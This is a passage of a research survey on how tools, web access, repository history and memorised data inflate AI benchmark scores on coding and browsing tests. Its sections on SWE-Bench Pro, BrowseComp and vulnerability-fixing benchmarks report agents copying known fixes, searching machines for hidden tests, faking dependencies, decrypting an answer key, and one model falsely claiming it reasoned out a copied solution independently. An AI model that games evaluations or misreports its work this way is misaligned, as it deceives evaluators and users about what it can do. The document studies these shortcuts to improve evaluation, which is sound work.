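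The 50 problems tested with code came from the same pool as the 100 tested without it. At 127 terms, Sol 5.6 therefore solved at least 47 problems with code that it had failed without code. The problems it solved with code barely overlap with those it solved without, whereas the calculator and image tools in earlier experiments mostly helped with problems the models could already solve. Smaller models show the same pattern. At 31 terms, Qwen3-30B-Thinking fell almost to chance without code and was nearly perfect with it.

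An interpreter also lets a model approach the problem as a programmer would and revise its first answer. To separate these benefits from execution, the researchers let two small Qwen3 models use code to solve a step with 31 known terms. They then switched the interpreter off and gave the models new rows for the next step. The working program and its output stayed in the context, and the models could revise their answer three times. Neither model succeeded in more than 0.4% of its 500 trials, which is no better than guessing.

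Extra computation does not explain the gain either. At 31 terms, average token use with and without code differed by at most about 35%, and the 30-billion-parameter models often used fewer tokens with code. Token counts can understate the computation that tool use requires, because pausing for a tool call may force the system to process earlier text again. *Beyond Accuracy* proposes a measure that includes this reprocessing, called prefill token equivalents, which expresses the computation for reading and writing text in one unit. But a modest difference in computation could hardly explain a rise from 3% to 100%.

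The model still had to work out how to cancel the known terms and narrow down the positions, then write a program to do it. At 127 terms, Qwen3-30B-Thinking often succeeded after running its code once, while the 4-billion-parameter version had to run and repair its code several times. Galanti (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse*, an article about the study, adds that these symbolic problems do not show how often the same collapse occurs in ordinary language tasks. The symbolic problems suit code unusually well because the whole calculation is exact.

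### What a model can reach within a length limit

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) give a general argument that tools should enlarge the set of solutions a model can reach. They begin with a task that requires the m-bit output of a random function. A model that can call the function gets the output at once, while one that can't has to guess and has a 2⁻ᵐ chance of being right, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

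The proof is sound, but it applies to any tool that supplies information the model lacks, including a file with the answer key. It shows that tools let a model reach more answers, but not whether the model derives those answers.

Their second argument is more relevant to puzzles. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of code, while a model that writes out each check needs tokens in proportion to the number of checks. Whatever the length limit, the written checks for some problems will exceed it while the code still fits. A model without tools cannot check ten million cases one by one, but it may still reach the answer by finding a proof that makes the checks unnecessary.

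To test the idea, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use Python on 10,000 mathematics problems and compared it with the original model working in text. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A gain at k = 1 may only mean that the model now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. With k = 256, the original model should get at least one correct answer even on problems it rarely solves. Figures are percentages, with the text result first and the Python result second.

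| Problems | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 → 78.3 | 90.0 → 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 → 68.4 | 86.7 → 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH, 512 hard problems | 35.9 → 51.3 | 68.4 → 82.0 |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gaps at 256 attempts are two and three problems. The Omni-MATH result is stronger. The model solved 15.4% of the problems (about 79) only with Python and 1.8% (about 9) only without it.

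The model with Python also had extra training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Python. Lin and Xu cite earlier work in which similar training without tools improved results on single attempts but not over many attempts, so training alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Testing the trained model without Python would have shown whether it does.

Lin and Xu also argue that the tool helps with more than calculation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each problem suits computation, and even on the least suitable problems the model with Python scored about 9% higher at 256 attempts. In one example, the task was to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon fits in a circle. The model used geometry to turn the question into an equation, then used Python to test all 10,000 pairs. A correct final answer reached this way can still come with a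 weaker written argument, as in the PyMath experiments.

How often a model calls a tool is a poor guide to how much the tool helps. When Lin and Xu trained the model to use code earlier, average code runs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 did not change. *AdaTIR* (2026) describes models that send trivial arithmetic to a tool after working out the logic. In *TIDE-Bench*, tools sometimes shortened a model's mathematical reasoning without improving its answers.

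### Who is doing the reasoning?

Shojaee and colleagues hold that only what a model does unaided counts as its reasoning. They compare a model using tools to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a mathematics exam. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the student understands the method. They say tools make a model more useful and raise its scores but "do not improve" its reasoning. They add that a model that cannot follow a long series of steps may not be reliable enough to write complex programs either.

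Lin and Xu take the opposite view, that a model that plans around what code can do is "thinking with tools". Koplow and colleagues also treat writing and running code as part of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Their results count against the worry about complex programs, at least in this setting, because models that failed to carry out the steps themselves wrote programs that carried them out correctly.

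The two sides are closer than they seem, because Shojaee and colleagues accept that tools become valuable when the program is not already known and the model has to reason to develop it. Random problems come closer to meeting that condition than the Tower of Hanoi does. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the purpose of a test. Running a program is a shortcut if the test is meant to measure whether a model can carry out steps by hand, but it is a legitimate way to derive the answer if the test is meant to measure whether a system can infer a hidden rule from data.

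### Taking the tool away

To test whether a model itself has changed, researchers can let it work or train with a tool, remove the tool, and compare its score with that of a model that never had the tool. If the first model scores higher, it has learned something it can use without the tool. If the scores are equal, the gain depended on having the tool. If the first model scores lower, it has come to rely on the tool or has lost a skill.

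Research on people uses a similar test. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) defines competence as what remains when the tool is gone. It contrasts maps, which leave lasting knowledge of an area, with satellite navigation, which is associated with poorer spatial memory. Comparison with someone who never had the tool is essential because, as *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) notes, people may do worse after losing a useful aid even if their own ability is unchanged.

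The Qwen3 models that lost access to their interpreter after a successful step kept none of the gain. This test measures what a model can carry over within one run, since the models' training did not change. It also could not have detected harm, because the models already scored close to chance at that depth without code.

In most of the available tests, training a model with a tool had little effect on its performance without the tool. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained two models to use tools and then tested them without any on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. One model's score went from 91.6% to 91.4% and the other's from 85.3% to 85.6%, so neither had become dependent on tools for this kind of problem or better at solving it. Similarly, an image model trained with a zoom tool and tested without it scored about the same as one trained without the tool.

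In a small project, Stanford University students trained a model with only half a billion parameters on a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. When tested without a calculator, a version that always had one in training solved 3.6% of the problems, while a version trained without one solved 36.8%. About two-thirds of the first version's attempts still contained calculator requests. In one attempt, where the target was 17, the model wrote 73 − 49 − 41, which equals −17, and then repeated calculator requests until it ran out of space without giving an answer. The low score may therefore partly reflect this habit rather than a lost ability to do arithmetic.

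When the students gradually withdrew the calculator during training, the model also solved 36.8% of problems without it. This avoided the loss, but in single attempts the model did no better than one trained without a calculator. The project used 50 test problems and trained each version once, so it shows that dependence can arise in a very small model but does not establish how common it is.

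## Web access and repository history in coding benchmarks

Many coding benchmarks consist of bugs whose fixes are already public. An agent that can access the web or the project's full history may find the fix instead of working it out. Jain reported in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes on one such benchmark. With access to both the web and the history blocked, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, so it could probably have solved most of those problems without retrieving the fix.

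### How a public bug fix becomes a test problem

Open-source programmers usually keep their code in a repository, a folder in which a program called git records every change as a commit. On GitHub, a website that hosts many repositories, users report bugs as issues and programmers submit fixes as pull requests.

SWE-bench, created in 2023, is a set of test problems built from repository records. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem combines an issue from one of 12 Python projects with the pull request that resolved it. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes two sets of hidden tests. The old code fails the first set, and the second checks that the change has not broken anything else.

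SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these problems that engineers reviewed. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 problems in a range of programming languages. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public problems from 11 projects, and many of them require changes to several files.

The fix to each problem is on the web with the rest of the project, and it may also be inside the test environment. Benchmark designers often copy a whole repository and then return its files to an earlier commit, which leaves the later commits in the history. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes web search and git history as two routes to the same fix, so blocking only one still lets a model find it through the other.

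Coding agents with web access do not always use it to look up the fix for a benchmark problem. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) gave agents web access on SWE-bench problems, and a manual check of the runs found no agent doing so. Web access made up less than 1% of tool calls.

### An audit of 731 runs

Jain works at Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool. Cursor built an agent to audit 731 trajectories of Opus 4.8 Max (the model at its highest effort setting) on SWE-Bench Pro. Cursor gave the agent each problem and the full trajectory, but not whether the run had passed, so the result could not influence the agent's verdict.

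The auditor found that in 57% of the runs, Opus 4.8 copied the accepted fix or the corrected file from the web almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history. At least 57% of the runs therefore used a shortcut, and the share is somewhat higher if few runs used both sources.

Agents sometimes worked out from the environment that a fix existed. In a Multilingual problem based on a 2019 bug, an agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of the program on the test machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and searched for the fix.

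Jain gives no error rate for the auditor, and Cursor has a commercial interest in the results. Its model, Composer 2.5, competes with Opus 4.8, and Jain recommends benchmarks made from private code, such as Cursor's CursorBench. However, Composer 2.5 had the largest fall in score that Jain reports on SWE-Bench Pro.

### The same problems in a sealed environment

Cursor then reran the models in a sealed environment. Before each run, it replaced the repository's history with a single commit, restoring the original history only for scoring. It also blocked network access except to approved package registries, the sites programmers install software components from.

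The table gives scores in percent. The last column is the fall as a share of the open score, which estimates shortcut dependence.

| Benchmark | Model | Open | Sealed | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1 | 73.0 | 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 28% |
| Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2 | 82.0 | 10% |
| Multilingual | Opus 4.7 Max | 84.8 | 80.5 | 5% |
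| Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3 | 76.1 | Under 1% |
| Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 10% |
| Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (extra high effort) | 77.8 | 74.4 | 4% |
| Multilingual | GPT-5.4 (extra high effort) | 79.0 | 75.2 | 5% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 also lost less than one point.

Sealing the environment reduces the apparent progress between models. On Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 Max in the open environment but only 6.0 points higher in the sealed one, so about 60% of the apparent improvement depended on access to the web or repository history. Raising Opus 4.8 from its lowest to its highest effort setting also helped less in the sealed environment, adding 7.7 points compared with 11.7 in the open one.

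Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models take these shortcuts far more often. The Opus results fit this, but GPT-5.5 lost slightly less than the older GPT-5.4.

### How many of the retrieved fixes did the model need?

The audit and the sealed run together show how far shortcut use can differ from shortcut dependence. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, which make up

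0.63 × 87.1 ≈ 54.9 points

of its score on SWE-Bench Pro. Sealing the environment cost it 14.1 points. If all the lost successes were ones with a retrieved fix, it needed the fix in

14.1 / 54.9 ≈ 26%

of them, and would have solved the other 74% anyway.

Some evaluators reject every success in which an agent used a forbidden route. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), for example, marked a successful run as failed if its trajectory contained either of two commands for reading git history that could not be fully disabled. Such a rule may be a fair penalty, but it gives a poor estimate of what a model can do alone. Rejecting all of Opus 4.8's retrieved successes would have given it a score of 32.2%, less than half its score in the sealed environment.

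The 74% figure assumes that the auditor correctly identified which runs retrieved the fix, and that sealing the environment blocked access to every fix and did no other harm. However, some issues contain links or images that an agent without web access cannot open. If the agent needed that information, part of the 14.1-point loss is unrelated to retrieved fixes, and the true dependence on them is lower. The true dependence is higher if agents could still reach some fixes in the sealed environment.

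The 14.1-point loss in the calculation is also a net figure, so Opus 4.8 may have lost more successes than that and gained others by chance. Jain's figures limit how many retrieved successes it could have lost. In the open environment, 32.2 points came from successes without a retrieved fix, and another 12.9 points were failures. Even if Opus 4.8 solved every one of those problems in the sealed environment, they would give it only 45.1 points. The remaining 27.9 points of its sealed score must come from problems where it had previously retrieved the fix. Those problems accounted for 54.9 points in the open environment, so Opus 4.8 still solved at least half of them.

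### Following individual problems

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct count. During the benchmark's revision, a leading model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 problems that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The model therefore did not need the copied fix on 68% of these problems, which is close to the 74% from Cursor's figures.

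This count is better evidence because it covers the same problems in both runs and shows which successes disappeared without assuming it. Some of the 114 losses would probably have occurred in any second run, which makes the count too high. It may also be too low, because a model that cannot reach GitHub may find the fix elsewhere or remember it.

Dan and colleagues also cite a result from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate revision of the benchmark. When its creators blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's successes became failures and 15 of its failures became successes. Blocking leaks should not help a model, so the 15 gains are probably variation between runs. A similar number of the losses may be too, which would leave roughly 170 that chance does not explain.

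Newer models do not necessarily retrieve more from the web. When the network was open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 runs (5.0%) on the revised benchmark's 642 problems, and downloaded the problem's own repository in 25. In a sealed environment, it solved 99.4% of them. The revised problems have clearer instructions and no leaked history, so Opus 5 may have had less reason to search than Opus 4.8.

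### Problems that only the original fix can pass

A retrieved fix is most useful when the test is faulty. One SWE-Bench Pro problem asked for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. Sometimes the scanner had to take an application's name from its folder, and the hidden test expected "Sample" where models reported "Sample.app". The instructions did not mention removing the ".app" ending. Every model that Dan and colleagues ran on the original version failed. After they added the missing rule, all five systems they tested succeeded.

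An agent that repairs the bug itself can miss such details and fail with a reasonable solution, whereas copying the original fix gets them right even if the agent doesn't know why they matter. Part of Opus 4.8's 14.1-point loss may therefore come from problems like this, where the sealed result understates its ability.

In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's problems were broken. An automated review with a final human check identified 200 of the 731 problems as broken, and engineers identified 249. Some of these problems are too lenient and let an incomplete fix pass, so the 30% does not measure how many reject good solutions. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

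Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 problems. They examined 27 repairs to instructions, 18 of which were for problems that every model had failed in the original version. The leading systems now all solve 15 of those 18. Because the revision changed the problems as well as the environment, Opus 5's 99.4% is not directly comparable with Opus 4.8's 73.0%.

### The effect of prompts and agent software

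Cursor's result for Opus 4.6 does not hold in every set-up. Jain blocked access to both the repository history and the web, and the model's score fell by less than one point. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) removed only the later commits from SWE-Bench Pro's repositories, and Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.45% to 50.58%.

The instructions may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude models did better when the prompt set a target such as 50 or more tool calls, and an agent that explores more is more likely to come across the fix. The leaked history had a larger effect when they told models to inspect it. Jain also notes that the model tried to find the fix more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping. Reliance on shortcuts, like the score, therefore depends on the harness and prompt as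 well as the model.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a comparable test on the 300 Multilingual problems. With the agent software held fixed, removing later commits lowered or left unchanged the score of each of eight models. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Opus 4.7's drop is larger than any Jain reports for it at five effort settings, even though Jain also restricted web access.

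The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, found in its own runs that models could get the fix from both the repository history and the web. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub's addresses, but gives no scores from before the change. With these restrictions, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, slightly above the 53.4% Anthropic had reported, so Anthropic's figure for this model does not seem to depend on leaked fixes.

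Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.8, which the software company Vellum quotes as 69.2%, also looks more like Jain's sealed score (73.0%) than the open one (87.1%). The inflated score in Cursor's study is therefore a reason for caution about that open environment, but it does not mean that every published score is equally inflated.

### Why sealing is difficult

The AI company Poolside discovered the leaks when a model it was training improved too quickly. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes a 20% jump on SWE-Bench Pro over one weekend, to about 64%. That score would have put the model ahead of much larger ones, but its scores on other benchmarks had not risen to match. The model had learned to find fixes in the repositories' history.

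After Poolside removed the later commits, agents looked for the projects on GitHub. When GitHub was blocked, they tried web archives, other code-hosting sites and package registries, though not all of these attempts succeeded. Cursor's sealed environment still allowed access to approved package registries. A registry can hold a later release that already contains the fix, so agents there may still have been able to retrieve some fixes.

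Blocking all web access also rules out the legitimate ways programmers use the web. Adams and colleagues mention an agent on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, that found a small program related to its task and used it as inspiration without copying it. They point out that recognising a similar, already solved problem is an important engineering skill. Some Terminal-Bench tasks also require a download before the agent can start.

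Blocking network access can lead to a different shortcut. Dan and colleagues saw a few agents create a fake software component when they could not download the real one, and they put it outside the code they were supposed to submit. The tests passed on the agents' own machines but failed when the researchers applied only the submitted changes to a clean copy of the project. The researchers now include this check in their procedure.

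The problem also occurs outside SWE-bench and its successors. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark for programming game rules, tested five combinations of model and agent software with and without network access. On problems taken from existing repositories, four of the five retrieved the original source code, and researchers found direct copying in the runs they read.

### Searching when there is nothing to find

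A sealed environment can also show whether models look for a fix that is not there. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, ran eight models three times on each of 20 new programming problems, in an environment that did not contain the answers.

Nearly every model tried to find them anyway. Some searched the repository's history, and some then searched the rest of the machine for newer code or hidden tests. Models made such attempts on 18 of the 20 problems, most often on the hardest ones. Shortcut dependence was zero by design because there was nothing to find, so an evaluator who looked only at the scores would have missed the behaviour.

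These models appear to search mainly when they are stuck, whereas Opus 4.8 in Cursor's open runs often retrieved fixes for problems it could solve alone. This difference affects estimates of how much models depend on retrieved fixes, because a fix found only after a model has failed to solve the problem is likely to change the result.

Gui ran Opus 4.8 separately and saw nothing that counted as an attempt, which is surprising because the model retrieved fixes in more than half of Cursor's runs. The two studies used different problems and set-ups. The results may differ because Opus 4.8 looks up a fix only when it recognises a public project with an accessible solution, but neither study tests this. Gui did not test any GPT models.

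Gui argues that models learn to search for answers during reinforcement learning, when the training environment leaks the answer and passing the tests earns a reward. This is plausible, and Poolside saw a model learn to search repository history during such training. To confirm it, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one in environments that leak answers and one in environments that don't, and compare how often each searches for answers.

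### Fixes remembered from training

Sealing an environment does not remove what a model learned in training. The projects in SWE-Bench Pro are public, and Dan and colleagues note that the fixes are older than the models they tested. Some of the fixes behind Opus 4.8's 73.0% in the sealed environment may therefore have been recalled from training rather than derived. The same may be true of some of the 74% of retrieved successes that it would have solved anyway.

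OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 partly for this reason. Its researchers had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns about each problem. GPT-5 had access to the fix and varied its questions to elicit memorized content. On some problems, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description.

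A model's ability to recite a fix when questioned does not prove that it recalled the fix during the test, but OpenAI has other evidence that recall affects scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's researchers considered almost impossible, mostly because of what the tests required. One test required a parameter name that the problem did not specify. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 mentioned that the parameter might have been added in a later version of the software, which it could not have learned from the code it was given.

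Faulty tests make a known fix more useful, whether the model remembers it or retrieves it. OpenAI reviewed 138 Verified problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

Recall seems to be a smaller problem on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But those tests date from February 2026 or earlier, and newer models may recall more.

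The security company Endor Labs tried to count remembered fixes in actual test runs. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, tested Anthropic's Fable 5 on 200 problems that involve fixing security vulnerabilities in real projects. The instructions prohibited looking up existing fixes. An automated process flagged suspicious solutions by signs such as their similarity to the original fix, and a model then inspected each one. It confirmed 38 cases of what Endor Labs calls cheating:

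| How the model obtained the fix | Cases |
|---|---|
| Remembered from training | 33 |
| Found in a corrected copy elsewhere in the environment | 4 |
| Found in the repository's history | 1 |

Compagna attributed a solution to memory when it contained details that the model could not have got from the problem or the code. One solution reproduced 34 lines of the original exactly, including unusual comments. Another cited a vulnerability's official catalogue number, which appeared nowhere in the task.

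*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) covers a range of models and agents and attributes 137 of 182 confirmed cases to memory. Compagna accepts that using remembered knowledge is often fine in ordinary programming, as it is for people. It counts as a shortcut here because the benchmark is meant to measure whether an agent can find the fix from the vulnerable code.

These counts can miss memorized fixes that a model writes differently from the original. A short fix can also match the original because there is only one sensible way to write it. Two of Fable 5's solutions to problems that no earlier system had solved were close to the original fixes. Compagna judged them probably genuine, partly because the trajectories showed the model working towards them.

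A model's account of its own reasoning is not always reliable evidence. In one run, Opus 4.8 read a corrected copy of the code and then wrote that the copy confirmed a solution it had "reasoned out independently". Compagna found no draft or idea of that solution earlier in the trajectory, and the submitted code matched the copy character for character.

Fable 5 reproduced fixes from memory at a similar rate when Endor Labs switched to Cursor's agent and ran it again. Endor Labs confirmed 29 cases in that run, 28 of them from memory. The share of problems with working code rose from 59.8% to 72.6% without an increase in detected recall.

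Results for a newer model suggest the same conclusion. In September, Compagna (2026) reported 17 confirmed cases for Fable 5.1, compared with 40 in the updated count for Fable 5, while the share of solutions that passed the security tests rose from 19.6% to 37.4%. An increase in obvious recall cannot explain this gain, although recall that left no trace might have contributed.

Researchers cannot delete a fix that a model has memorised, but they can change the problem so that the model is less likely to recognise it. Compagna suggests renaming parts of the code, reorganising it and rewriting its comments without changing what it does. These changes may also make the problem harder to understand, so researchers could test them on problems too recent for the model to have seen in training as well as on older ones. If the model's score fell equally on both, the changes had probably made the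 code harder to read. A larger fall on the older problems would suggest that the model had been relying on memory.

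## Search tools that find the answer key

A coding agent takes a shortcut when it looks up a published fix and copies it, but a web search test requires agents to look things up. Evaluators therefore have to distinguish pages that contain evidence, meaning facts from which an agent can work out the answer, from pages that act as an answer key because they contain both the test question and its answer. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) use the term search-time contamination for cases where a search turns up clues that come from the test itself. This is a form of runtime contamination.

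### How BrowseComp questions work

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI designed to test web browsing. The question writers started from a fact they knew and worked backwards to a question that is hard to answer by searching, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*. A typical question, quoted in part in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), asks for the name of a learning institution that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. Only one institution should fit all the clues, though many fit any single clue.

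*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the question writers confirmed that existing models could not solve their questions. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) says the questions are meant to test whether an agent can navigate the web interactively and creatively to find obscure information.

The answers are short and easy to verify. This makes marking simple, but it also lets an agent that already has the answer find real pages to support it in a few searches.

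### Claude Opus 4.6 and the answer key

Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp both as a single agent and as a team, with a lead agent delegating research to subagents. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes two questions from the team runs. On one of them, after hundreds of failed searches, the model began to suspect that the question was artificial, identified the benchmark it came from, and obtained the protected answer key.

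On 16 other questions, the model tried the same approach and failed. In four cases, it searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and gave no usable answer, so attempting a shortcut can also lower a score. Anthropic does not regard the behaviour as an alignment failure, because nobody had restricted how the model could search. It is still a shortcut, because BrowseComp is meant to measure whether an agent can find the answer from the clues.

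Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports 11 answers in the team run that the model reached by unintended routes. These are presumably the two from the answer key and nine that had leaked onto the web. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, the model answered 8 correctly. The overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a difference of three questions, so all 11 original answers must have been correct.

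The model therefore did not need the leaked answer on 73% of these 11 questions. Similarly, in coding benchmarks, models could solve roughly 70% of the problems for which they had copied a fix without using the copied fixes. But the sample of 11 is small, and because it included only questions the model had answered correctly, a rerun could only lower the score.

For the single agent, an improved check found three unintended solutions that an earlier check had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The team's score was corrected by the same amount, but only the team's corrected score estimates what the model can do without the shortcut. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of the team's flagged answers wrong, the team's score would have been 85.94%.

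The Decoder reports rates of 0.87% for the team and 0.24% for the single agent, which correspond to these 11 and 3 questions. A team may search more widely and so have more chances to come across an answer. However, if no question was in both groups and each case was equally likely to come from either setup, 14 cases would split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time. The single agent's true rate may also be higher, because its three cases are only those that the earlier check missed.

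### How often agents meet published answers

Han and colleagues tested three of Perplexity's search agents on benchmarks that do not require a web search. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level questions, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual ones, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The researchers counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a page with the benchmark's name in its address from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The table gives the percentage of contaminated questions.

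| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36 | 1.20 | 2.34 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44 | 1.11 | 1.90 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36 | 0.99 | 4.15 |

On HLE, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the others, and Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Unlike Anthropic's 11 questions, these were selected by which pages the agent had retrieved, not by whether its answer was right, so chance alone should not lower the second score.

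Other websites may also contain answers. Blocking Hugging Face lowered overall HLE and SimpleQA scores much less than turning off search did. Without search, Sonar Deep Research's HLE score fell to about a third of its score with search. Most of the benefit of search must therefore come from other sites, but these results don't show how much came from evidence and how much from copied answers.

Limiting searches to pages published before each benchmark's release also lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA. This suggests that later pages helped, perhaps in some cases because they discussed or copied the questions. But Perplexity's date filter can miss pages with no recorded date, and a later page can be a legitimate source.

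In 2025, Han and colleagues found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for leaked answers on any website and found that Google's Gemini Deep Research encountered them far more often. On 60 of 100 questions from the medical benchmark MedQA, it visited a page that contained both the question and its answer. Yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it could evidently answer nearly all of the questions without the leaked answers.

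### How a small change in the total hides a large effect

The effect on the total score is

change in total = share of questions affected × change on those questions.

Sonar Pro met a suspect page on 84 of the 2,500 HLE questions, or 3.36%. If blocking the pages lowers accuracy on those questions by 15 percentage points, the total falls by

0.0336 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points,

or about 13 answers. For Opus 4.6's team run, the same formula gives 0.0087 × 27 ≈ 0.24 points.

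A drop of 13 answers is hard to detect in the total. Suppose that between the two runs, 240 of the other 2,416 answers change by chance, each as likely to improve as to get worse. The net change in those answers has a standard deviation of √240, or about 15 answers, which is larger than the drop.

The same drop is much clearer in the 84 affected questions. If 20 answers go from right to wrong and 7 go from wrong to right, the exact paired test gives p ≈ 0.02. An evaluator who compares only the totals would probably conclude that the leaks made no difference, even though half a point can decide which of two closely matched agents ranks first.

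### Blocking known answer pages

A blocklist stops an agent from opening pages that evaluators know contain answers. For HLE, Anthropic applies one to both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. A blocklist misses copies that nobody has listed. HLE's owners restrict access to the original dataset, but Han and colleagues found unrestricted copies that other users had uploaded. Some of these users had removed the canary string, a marker that helps developers keep test data out of training.

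An address is also poor evidence of what a page contains. Han and colleagues searched Hugging Face addresses for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete". Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish between three levels of leak:

- The search results include a site that hosts benchmarks or exam questions.
- A page contains the question's wording or source text, but not the answer.
- A page contains both the question and the answer.

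The researchers tested an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks. When the search results included a suspicious web address, the agent was more accurate than on other questions in four benchmarks and less accurate in two. Reading a page that contained the answer had a much clearer effect. On MedQA, the agent's working answer was correct 8% of the time before it read such a page and 90% of the time afterwards. Part of this rise may come from the agent settling on an answer, since the researchers counted having no answer yet as wrong.

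The distinction matters for the paper's headline result, that contamination raised scores by up to 4% on HLE. This figure appears to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 medical questions from HLE (24.8%) and its accuracy on those without a suspicious address (20.8%). But the agent found a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, so those pages could have added at most 2 points.

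Restricting an agent to approved sources doesn't always prevent leaks either. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on the same 100 MedQA questions. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leak rate was 78%.

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) judge contamination by what a test claims to measure. Reading the article a PubMedQA question came from is therefore a shortcut if the test claims to measure interpretation of medical data, but not if it claims to measure literature search.

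### Reading trajectories

Evaluators can also check afterwards what an agent read. For HLE, Anthropic has Claude Sonnet 4.5 flag suspicious trajectories, then people review the flagged ones and count confirmed cases as wrong. An improved version of this process later caught three cases that the original had missed, which lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. On one medical benchmark, Wang and colleagues' model judge found 83.3% of the answer leaks that people had identified, with no false alarms.

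Angulo and colleagues argue that evaluators must repeat this check for every run, because a benchmark's creators cannot know which pages a future agent will find. Outsiders often can't do this because many commercial agents show only a summary and a list of sources. Publishing full trajectories would help, but Han and colleagues warn that it can also spread the benchmark's answers.

### Checking that the sources support the answer

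An evaluator may instead require that the pages an agent cites support its answer. This check catches an agent that cites only the answer key. It would not catch Opus 4.6 in one of its two successful cases, because the model confirmed the key's answer with an ordinary web search before submitting it.

An agent can do the same with an answer it remembers. *LiveBrowseComp* gave models four attempts at each BrowseComp question without any tools, and MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once. When the models could search, more than half of their queries used information that had first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page. Tracing where the answer first appears is therefore a better test than checking the final citations, but it is not conclusive, because a good researcher also guesses and then looks for evidence.

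The researchers also used *BrowseComp-Plus*, which replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and deleted every document that supported an answer. Across six models, average accuracy was 26.1% without tools but 6.2% when the models searched this reduced collection. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their guesses. But some of the remaining documents were deliberately misleading, so the drop may reflect how easily bad search results distract a model, as random crops distracted image agents.

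### Fresh questions

Models are less likely to remember the answers to new questions, and agents can't find the answer key online until someone publishes it. Each of the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was created. Without tools, every model scored below 2%.

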